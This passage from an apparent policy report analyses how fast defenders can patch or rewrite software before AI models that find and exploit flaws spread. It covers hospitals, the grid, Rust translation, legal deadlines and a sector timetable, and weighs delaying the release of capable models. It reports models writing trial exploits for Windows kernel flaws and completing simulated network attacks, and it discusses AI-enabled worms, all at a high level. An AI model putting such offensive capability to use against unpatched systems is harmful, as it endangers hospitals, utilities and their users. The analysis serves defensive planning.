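Attackers began exploiting the WordPress flaw only after the patch was released. ELLIO's *wp2shell in the wild under 48 hours from patch to mass exploitation* suggests that they worked out the exploit from the patch.

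| Flaw | First known attacks | Mass attempts | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP, October 2026 | 4 days before the patch | Within an hour of the announcement | Break-ins on a decoy, no confirmed breach by 26 October |
| cPanel, April 2026 | About 64 days before the patch | Within a day of exploit details becoming public | About 40,000 servers compromised |
| WordPress, 2026 | The morning after the patch | Within two days of the patch | No reliable count |

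WordPress responded by forcing automatic updates on sites that could receive them. Forced updates are probably the only way to install a fix for a flaw like this one fast enough to protect most sites. They would not have helped during the two months when cPanel had no patch.

### Why installation is slow

**Browsers and phones** come closest to keeping up. Chrome and Firefox download patches automatically and install them at the next restart. Apple sends updates straight to iPhones, but many Android phones get Google's patches only after their manufacturers adapt them. Browser and phone makers can try an update on a small share of users first, and a failed update rarely endangers anyone. Automatic updates carry their own risk. In July 2024, a faulty one from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some in hospitals and airlines.

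Hospitals can't restart a scanner or an infusion pump whenever a patch appears. Usually the manufacturer has to test and approve the patch for that model, and then the hospital has to find a time when no patient needs the machine. In September 2022 the FBI cited research in which 53% of connected devices in hospitals had known critical vulnerabilities. It also warned that medical equipment often stays in use for 10 to 30 years.

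The WannaCry attack of May 2017 is still the clearest example of the harm that delayed patching can do. Microsoft had released the patch for supported versions of Windows 59 days earlier, which isn't much longer than the median delay Verizon reported for 2025. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and led to thousands of cancelled appointments.

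Power companies' rules allow them to install fixes slowly. The North American reliability standard CIP-007 gives operators of important grid systems 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it, so a company can take 70 days and still comply. Operators can also write a plan to reduce the risk in some other way instead. Some control systems can't stop every 70 days for patching. If a plant shuts down for maintenance once a year, a patch that arrives on a random day waits six months on average.

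**Water companies** are often small and may have no security staff. In 2024 the inspector general of the US Environmental Protection Agency had 1,062 drinking-water systems examined over the internet. Ninety-seven, serving about 27 million people, had critical or high-risk vulnerabilities. The examination covered only what an outsider could see, so it probably missed weaknesses in equipment behind the companies' firewalls.

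**Old routers and appliances** may never get a patch. Sanabria notes that PHP is in 12-year-old home routers, storage boxes and the control pages of company equipment. He considers these low risk as long as strangers can't reach them. Firewalls and remote-access equipment are a greater worry because they have to be reachable from the internet. Even when patches existed, organisations fully fixed barely half of the exploited flaws in such products, according to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, an article on Verizon's previous report. If the maker has stopped supporting a device, the owner has to replace it or disconnect it from the internet.

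### Adoption of hardened replacements

Rewritten and verified software also has to reach users, and the record suggests that it spreads when nobody has to change anything to use it. HACL\* is a verified cryptographic library by researchers at Inria in France, Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University. They write the code and proofs in F\*, a specialised language, and a tool translates the code into ordinary C. In 2017 Mozilla put HACL\*'s version of Curve25519, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key, into Firefox 57. The new code did the same job as the old code, so the rest of the browser didn't have to change, and automatic updates delivered it to users.

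Python followed the same pattern. By 2025 its developers had replaced all of the language's default hash functions with about 15,000 lines of C generated from HACL\*. The work took about two and a half years, but Python programmers didn't have to change their code.

Many of the same researchers also built miTLS, a verified version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts connections to websites. The project was very productive scientifically and led its developers to discover serious attacks on other TLS software, but miTLS never became a common replacement for OpenSSL. A likely reason is that programs built on OpenSSL depend on its particular functions, settings and ways of handling certificates. Switching to miTLS would mean changing and retesting each one, whereas Mozilla had only a few functions to swap.

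When Intel's IDEAS uses AI to translate a shared library into Rust, it would be better to keep the wrappers that let C programs call the new code. Without them, most existing users would have to rewrite their own programs to adopt the safer version.

A replacement also has to copy small details of the original's behaviour. Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, included safer Rust versions of many basic Linux commands. One of them, `date`, gave the current time instead of the time a file had last changed. Ubuntu's automatic update system used that time to work out when it had last checked for updates. The last check therefore always appeared recent, and the system stopped looking for new updates. The developers fixed the mistake quickly, but until then some computers did not get security patches automatically.

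### Legal duties

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of software and connected devices to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. A fuller notice is due within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. From 11 December 2027, when the Act's main duties begin, makers will also have to provide security updates for as long as they expect people to use the product, normally at least five years, and turn on automatic updates by default where suitable.

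The Act could greatly reduce the number of new devices that go without patches. It does little for devices already in use, and it doesn't require a hospital or water company to install the patches that makers provide. The reporting duty is also too recent for anyone to know whether it speeds up fixes.

The United States has more experience with deadlines. In November 2021 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix the flaws in its catalogue, normally within two weeks for new ones. Bitsight found in 2024 that these agencies were 63% more likely than other organisations to meet the deadlines. The order may not explain the whole difference, because agencies differ from companies in other ways, but the result suggests that a short list with firm dates works better than general advice. In February 2026 CISA ordered agencies to find and remove unsupported equipment at the edge of their networks,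 most of it within 12 to 18 months. Neither order binds private companies, which own much of the country's infrastructure.

American requests for safer languages have been weaker. CISA and the FBI asked software makers to publish plans by 1 January 2026 for dealing with memory errors in existing products, starting with exposed code and code that handles cryptography. A company could ignore the request without penalty, or publish a plan and then rewrite very little code.

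### Can AI shorten the delay?

AI could help operators find every copy of a vulnerable library, test a patch on a replica of their systems, and write instructions for undoing it if something breaks. That would shorten the technical part of the delay, but a hospital would still have no spare scanner to use during patching, and a power plant would still have no extra shutdown in which to patch. Verizon's figures are too old to show whether the tools of 2026 have made any difference, and there was little sign of a difference in the PHP emergency. PHP's maintainers used AI to sort and check reports, but people still worked on every patch, and a volunteer packaged the result.

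The quickest protection in October came from companies that serve many sites. Large hosts could patch their customers' servers before the release, and Cloudflare could add a firewall rule for the sites behind its network. Such rules are only a stopgap, because an attacker may find a variant of the attack that they don't block, but they can give more time to operators who need weeks to test a patch.

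Attackers also face delays, because they have to make an exploit reliable on many kinds of server, find victims worth attacking, and turn access into money without getting caught. Some of these delays are shrinking. Help Net Security reports that Mandiant found criminals who break into a network now hand access to a partner in about 22 seconds. The difficulty of making exploits reliable, which protected PHP, may not last either, since AI models improved so much at that kind of work in 2026. Operators who need a manufacturer's approval or a scheduled shutdown have no comparable way to speed up.

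## How long would hardening take, and can it finish in time?

Models that can attack well-protected software will probably become cheap and easy to get during 2027, and most of the world's software won't be hardened by then. Browsers and cloud services have the best chance of being finished in time. Shared libraries will probably take several years, and some factory and hospital equipment will stay vulnerable until someone replaces it.

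### The share of flaws closed

Take all the serious flaws in the software that people use today. Defenders have closed one on a particular computer only when somebody has found it and written a correct fix, the maintainer has released the fix, and the operator has installed it. By any given date,

share closed = found × fixed × released × installed

Each number is a share of what got through the step before, so "fixed" means the share of found flaws that have a correct fix. With invented values of 80%, 60%, 90% and 50%, the share closed is

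0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.216, or about 22%

The table shows what happens when one step improves and the others stay the same.

| Step | Value | Share closed if 10 points higher | Share closed if perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found | 80% | 24% | 27% |
| Fixed | 60% | 25% | 36% |
| Released | 90% | 24% | 24% |
| Installed | 50% | 26% | 43% |

Installation has the lowest value of any step, so it has the most room for improvement, though a gain of ten points may take much more effort at one step than at another.

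The most dangerous open flaws are those whose patch is public but not installed, because attackers can study the patch. In this example, they make up another 22% of all flaws. AI has made them easier to exploit. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites a test in which Claude Mythos Preview wrote trial exploits for 18 of 21 recent Windows kernel flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. If defenders found every flaw but changed nothing else, the share of flaws closed would rise from 22% to 27%. The share with a public patch that half the computers lack would also rise from 22% to 27%.

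Real values vary widely. By November 2026, maintainers had patched 12% of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and organisations fully fixed 26% of the catalogued exploited flaws in 2025. Multiplying these two figures by a finding rate of 80% gives a share closed of 2.5%. That is too pessimistic, because the two figures cover different flaws and a company with one unpatched computer may count as not having fixed the flaw. Mozilla, by contrast, fixed every Firefox flaw that Mythos Preview found. If 95% of users install the update, the share closed depends almost entirely on how many flaws the model missed.

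A good Rust translation removes memory errors without anyone having to find them, so for these errors the share of code translated replaces the first two steps in the calculation. Users still have to install the translated software.

### Targets for 2030

The Great Refactor is meant to translate 100 million lines of code into Rust before 2030. Bradley and Sastry budgeted for five years of work, but daily.dev's *AI Code Transforms C to Rust for Safer Software*, a summary of an IEEE Spectrum article, lists raising the project's $100 million among the challenges ahead. If work began in January 2027, three years would remain, and the 15 reviewers would together have to approve about 150,000 lines every working day, compared with 91,000 over five years.

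Galen Hunt's aim of eliminating Microsoft's C and C++ by 2030 is further from completion. If Microsoft has a billion lines, removing them in four years means translating about 20 million a month, roughly 40 times the size of Bun. In December 2025 Hunt wrote that his team's tools already worked at scale on tasks such as understanding code, but it was still hiring an engineer to help make large translations possible. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reported at the end of October that Windows, Linux, Android and Git were all keeping their C and adding Rust beside it.

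DARPA's TRACTOR programme (Translating All C to Rust) aims to produce automatic translations as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write. Its manager, Dan Wallach, proposed the idea in December 2022, and six teams started work in June 2025 (Wallach 2026, *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*). If TRACTOR lasts as long as DARPA's earlier HACMS programme, about five years, it will end around 2030. The teams have made good progress on small programs, but Arvinte and Cornelius still list low-level firmware as an open challenge.

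Wallach quotes an industry estimate that rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. The AI that translated Bun cost 31 cents a line. Even if human labour accounts for most of the larger figure, generating the code no longer makes these targets hard to meet. Wallach thinks the harder task is to produce enough evidence that a translation behaves like the old code to persuade a team to switch.

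Other projects will deliver results too late for the first wave of attacks. Slashdot's *Canonical is Funding a PhD to Automate C to Rust Translation* (2026) reports that Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, agreed in August 2026 to help fund a three-year PhD on automatically translating large C programs to Rust. Finished rewrites also need time to mature. In Ubuntu 26.10, the basic commands for copying, moving and deleting files are written in Rust. Botmonster Tech counts 44 security advisories for Ubuntu's Rust tools, none about memory errors.

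### What forecasters expected

Forecasters have been right so far that AI would not quickly cause an infrastructure disaster. In Metaculus' *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023), 82 people gave a 0.5% chance that such a disaster would be widely blamed on an AI cyberattack before 2025, and none was. In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025), 67 forecasters gave a final estimate of 4% that such an attack would significantly disrupt infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026. That didn't happen either.

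The RAND result is the more reassuring of the two because even a two-hour outage or a loss of over $1 million could have met the question's threshold. But the question excluded attacks by criminals with no ties to a state, and it closed before the rise in AI-assisted attacks that several governments reported in the autumn.

Forecasters did worse at predicting what AI would be able to do. Halstead and Righetti, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, surveyed security experts and people with strong forecasting records between July 2025 and January 2026, with 17 to 21 respondents in each round. They asked about worms, which are programs that spread by themselves between computers. The two most damaging worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, appeared in 2017 within two months of a leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti call these exploits elite, meaning that they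 worked against widely used software without anyone clicking on anything and gave the attacker extensive control.

The survey asked when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to build an elite exploit in three months. The median expert chose 2031 or 2032, and the median forecaster 2029 or 2030 (the study's summary and detailed results differ by a year). Halstead and Righetti now consider these dates too late. Mythos Preview had not produced an exploit with every elite feature, but Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that an open version of it without safeguards would meet the survey's threshold.

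If such a model were freely available, the median expert expected worms to cause $67 billion of damage a year instead of $15 billion. Halstead and Righetti find even $15 billion implausibly high, given the record of past worms. They estimate an increase of $1 to $10 billion a year, which is more believable, though they stress that the evidence behind it is patchy.

### The Y2K repair

Ammann and Fisher both compare hardening with the Y2K repairs, which stopped programs from mistaking the year 2000 for 1900. Large organisations did most of this work between about 1996 and 1999. Gartner estimated the worldwide cost at $300 to $600 billion. By comparison, the cash grants and donations for open-source security in 2026 total at most $16.5 million.

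Progress on fixing the Year 2000 bug was slow until the deadline was close. Only about a fifth of the US government's most important systems were ready in mid-1997, but more than nine tenths were ready by the end of March 1999, the government's target date. American companies had to tell investors how their preparations were going, so a late start was hard to hide.

Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the Y2K repairs were worth the money. The economist John Quiggin pointed out that countries and small businesses that had done little to prepare also had few serious problems. Supporters of the repairs reply that these countries depended less on computers and could use corrected software that others had paid for. The danger was real. A computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave 154 of them wrong estimates of their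 risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome, and nobody noticed until May. Repairing the most important systems was probably necessary, and some of the remaining spending was probably wasted. If hardening succeeds, people will have the same argument about it, because nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

Y2K was an easier problem in several ways. Engineers knew what kind of mistake to look for and when it would cause trouble, and nobody was trying to exploit the ones they missed. Even so, many ran short of time and used a shortcut called windowing, in which a program reads 00 to 19, for example, as 2000 to 2019. That postponed the problem for 20 years. Putting an old system behind a barrier is similarly quick and often sensible, but someone has to remember to fix the system itself later.

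### The move to post-quantum cryptography

The move to post-quantum cryptography is a closer parallel, because it involves attackers and has no certain deadline. A large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. NIST invited replacements in 2016 and published the first standards in August 2024. Its draft plan discourages the most common older methods after 2030 and forbids all the vulnerable ones after 2035. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to work out by 2028 what they need to change, finish the most important changes by 2031 and complete the rest by 2035. If the whole effort finishes on time, it will have taken almost 20 years. In 2024 the White House estimated that the move would cost civilian federal agencies $7.1 billion over ten years.

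Some parts have moved much faster. Cloudflare reported that post-quantum methods of agreeing on a secret key protected about 2% of its connections in early 2024. By October 2025 they protected more than half of the web traffic that people, rather than bots, sent through its network. Browser makers and Cloudflare did this by changing their software's defaults, so users didn't have to do anything. Replacing the certificates that prove a website's identity had barely begun, because that requires changes by many more organisations.

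In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own switch up to the first half of 2027, about eight years before the governments' final date, after their models found weaknesses in existing cryptography. A company that controls its own software can switch early, but a bank that depends on hundreds of suppliers can't do so alone. Hardening is likely to follow the same pattern, with a few companies protecting a large share of users quickly and everyone else taking a decade or more.

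### Who ends up ahead?

Mozilla expects defenders to gain a lasting advantage, because a program has a finite number of flaws and its owner can search new code before attackers see it. Defenders also benefit when both sides find the same flaws, since fixing a flaw then takes it away from attackers. Halstead and Righetti think automation may make such overlaps more common, although different models and instructions could make them rarer. The strongest evidence against Mozilla's view would be successively better models each finding many serious flaws in a program its owner had already searched and patched several times. The evidence from curl is mixed so far, because repeated searches kept finding flaws but the latest batch was minor.

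Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that attackers will lead for a dangerous period before defenders recover. AI does little to speed up the installation of patches, so risk rises while users are still installing them. Risk then falls as versions that developers have checked with AI replace older ones. Apple and Google release a new operating system about once a year, so Halstead and Righetti estimate that defenders would begin to benefit 6 to 12 months after the AI tools appear. Anthropic also expects a risky "interim period" followed by much safer software.

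History gives some reason to think hardening can finish in time. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of systems. Such attacks became much rarer after companies improved their security. But those hackers didn't get better tools every few months. If defenders need 6 to 12 months to recover from each new generation of models, and a much stronger generation arrives every six months, they would have no safe period between generations. They would recover only when new models stopped finding many serious flaws that the previous ones had missed.

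Two observations would count against the idea of a dangerous but temporary interval. The interval would not have been very dangerous if open-weight models as capable as Mythos Preview spread during 2027 and successful attacks didn't increase. If attackers were still breaking into fully updated software more and more often in 2029, the danger would not have been temporary.

Pessimists expect attackers to stay ahead because old systems never catch up. In *Attackers are targeting open-source AI just as Big Tech is embracing it* (Tucker, 2026), security professionals say of the patching race, "We're going to be doing this forever." Van Deursen accepts that Microsoft might rewrite its own code, but doubts that this will help the old systems behind taxes, payments and social security. A steady fall in break-ins through old equipment would count against the pessimistic view, as would a recovery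 in the share of exploited flaws that organisations fully fix, which fell in Verizon's latest figures.

Each of these views could be right about different kinds of software. Mozilla can search its own browser for vulnerabilities and update it, but nobody can do either for a router whose maker has gone out of business. Defenders could gain a lasting lead in browsers in the same year that attackers extend their lead in factory equipment.

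### A timetable by class of system

The dates below are the author's estimates, not published forecasts. They show when defenders might have closed 80% of the serious flaws that a model like Mythos Preview could find in software in use today. To reach 80%, defenders need to get about 95% of flaws through each of the four steps.

| Class of system | 80% closed (author's estimate) | Slowest step | Quicker protection |
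|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services and browsers | Mid-2027 to end of 2028 | Finding the flaws | Sandboxes |
| Shared libraries | 2029 to 2033 | Checking fixes, then updating copies in other products | Rewriting parsers first |
| Business systems | 2031 to 2040 | Testing changes without interrupting service | Limiting who can connect |
| Operational technology | 2035 to 2050 | Approvals and shutdowns | Isolation, in one to four years |
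| Abandoned devices | 2032 to 2045, by replacement | Nobody is left to write a fix | Disconnection |

Cloud companies and browser makers own their code, employ people to fix it and can update it without waiting for anyone else. They also got the best models first. The later date allows for new models that find flaws the earlier ones missed.

Shared libraries themselves could be hardened well before 2029, since Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. But many reports wait a long time for someone to look at them, and after each patch, manufacturers have to update the copies of the library in their own products. Wallach recommends starting with parsers, and says hand-written ones are arguably the source of 80% of the CVEs in C and C++ code. If that is even roughly right, rewriting the parsers in a few hundred libraries would remove much of the danger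 long before anyone finished rewriting the rest.

Hardening time varies most for business systems. A company that has good tests and can run old and new versions side by side might finish early in the range. A bank that has to replace its main platform may not have started, and the replacement alone could take five years, as it did at Commonwealth Bank of Australia.

Operational technology lasts for decades, and safety rules slow changes to it further. Wallach notes that several companies already sell versions of Rust that meet the main safety standard for cars, while suppliers are still working towards approval for aircraft and railways. When this class is hardened depends mostly on when owners replace their equipment, so better AI would bring the date forward only a little, and isolation matters more here than for any other class.

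For abandoned devices, the finish date depends on how soon owners replace or disconnect them, though the EU's Cyber Resilience Act should slow the rate at which more devices are abandoned.

Even if open-weight models don't reach Mythos Preview's level until the end of 2027, only cloud services and browsers have a realistic chance of being ready. A company that relies mainly on them will be much safer than one that runs its own old servers, even if both install every patch the day it arrives.

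### What delaying a model's release buys

AI companies can give defenders more time by delaying the release of capable models. Halstead and Righetti asked experts and forecasters about a plan to give Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Google and three vetted groups of bug hunters an unrestricted model four months before everyone else could download it. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought this would make a worm causing over $10 billion of damage less likely than immediate open release would. Respondents disagreed widely about how much less likely. Several thought four months was too short, and some argued that the eventual open release would cancel the benefit.

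A rough calculation suggests that four months is too short for most operators. Suppose defenders need 60 days to find the flaws and write and release the patches, which leaves the rest of the delay for installation. The table assumes, as before, that the number of unpatched computers halves over each median installation time, which is 43 days in Verizon's data and 174 days in Bitsight's.

| Delay before open release | Days left to install | Still vulnerable with a 43-day median | Still vulnerable with a 174-day median |
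|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 60 | 38% | 79% |
| 8 months | 180 | 5% | 49% |
| 12 months | 300 | 1% | 30% |

For organisations that patch fairly quickly, the second four months help almost as much as they possibly could, and another four add little. Slower organisations keep benefiting for a year or more. The real numbers would be worse for both groups, because some operators never install the patch and some flaws take much longer than 60 days to fix.

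One company's delay also helps only until another company releases a similar model. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off general sale in April 2026, yet by May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could also complete one of AISI's simulated attacks on a whole company network. Delays do little against governments that have their own models or can steal one. Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected safeguards on released models to stop mainly less skilled attackers. Restricting access also keeps the model from defenders who aren't on the approved list, including many of the maintainers who would have to fix the flaws.

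How much a delay helps depends on which step defenders use it for. Maintainers already have a long list of unpatched flaws, and four more months of searching would add to it. Defenders would shorten that list by using the four months for paid help with fixing flaws and installing patches.
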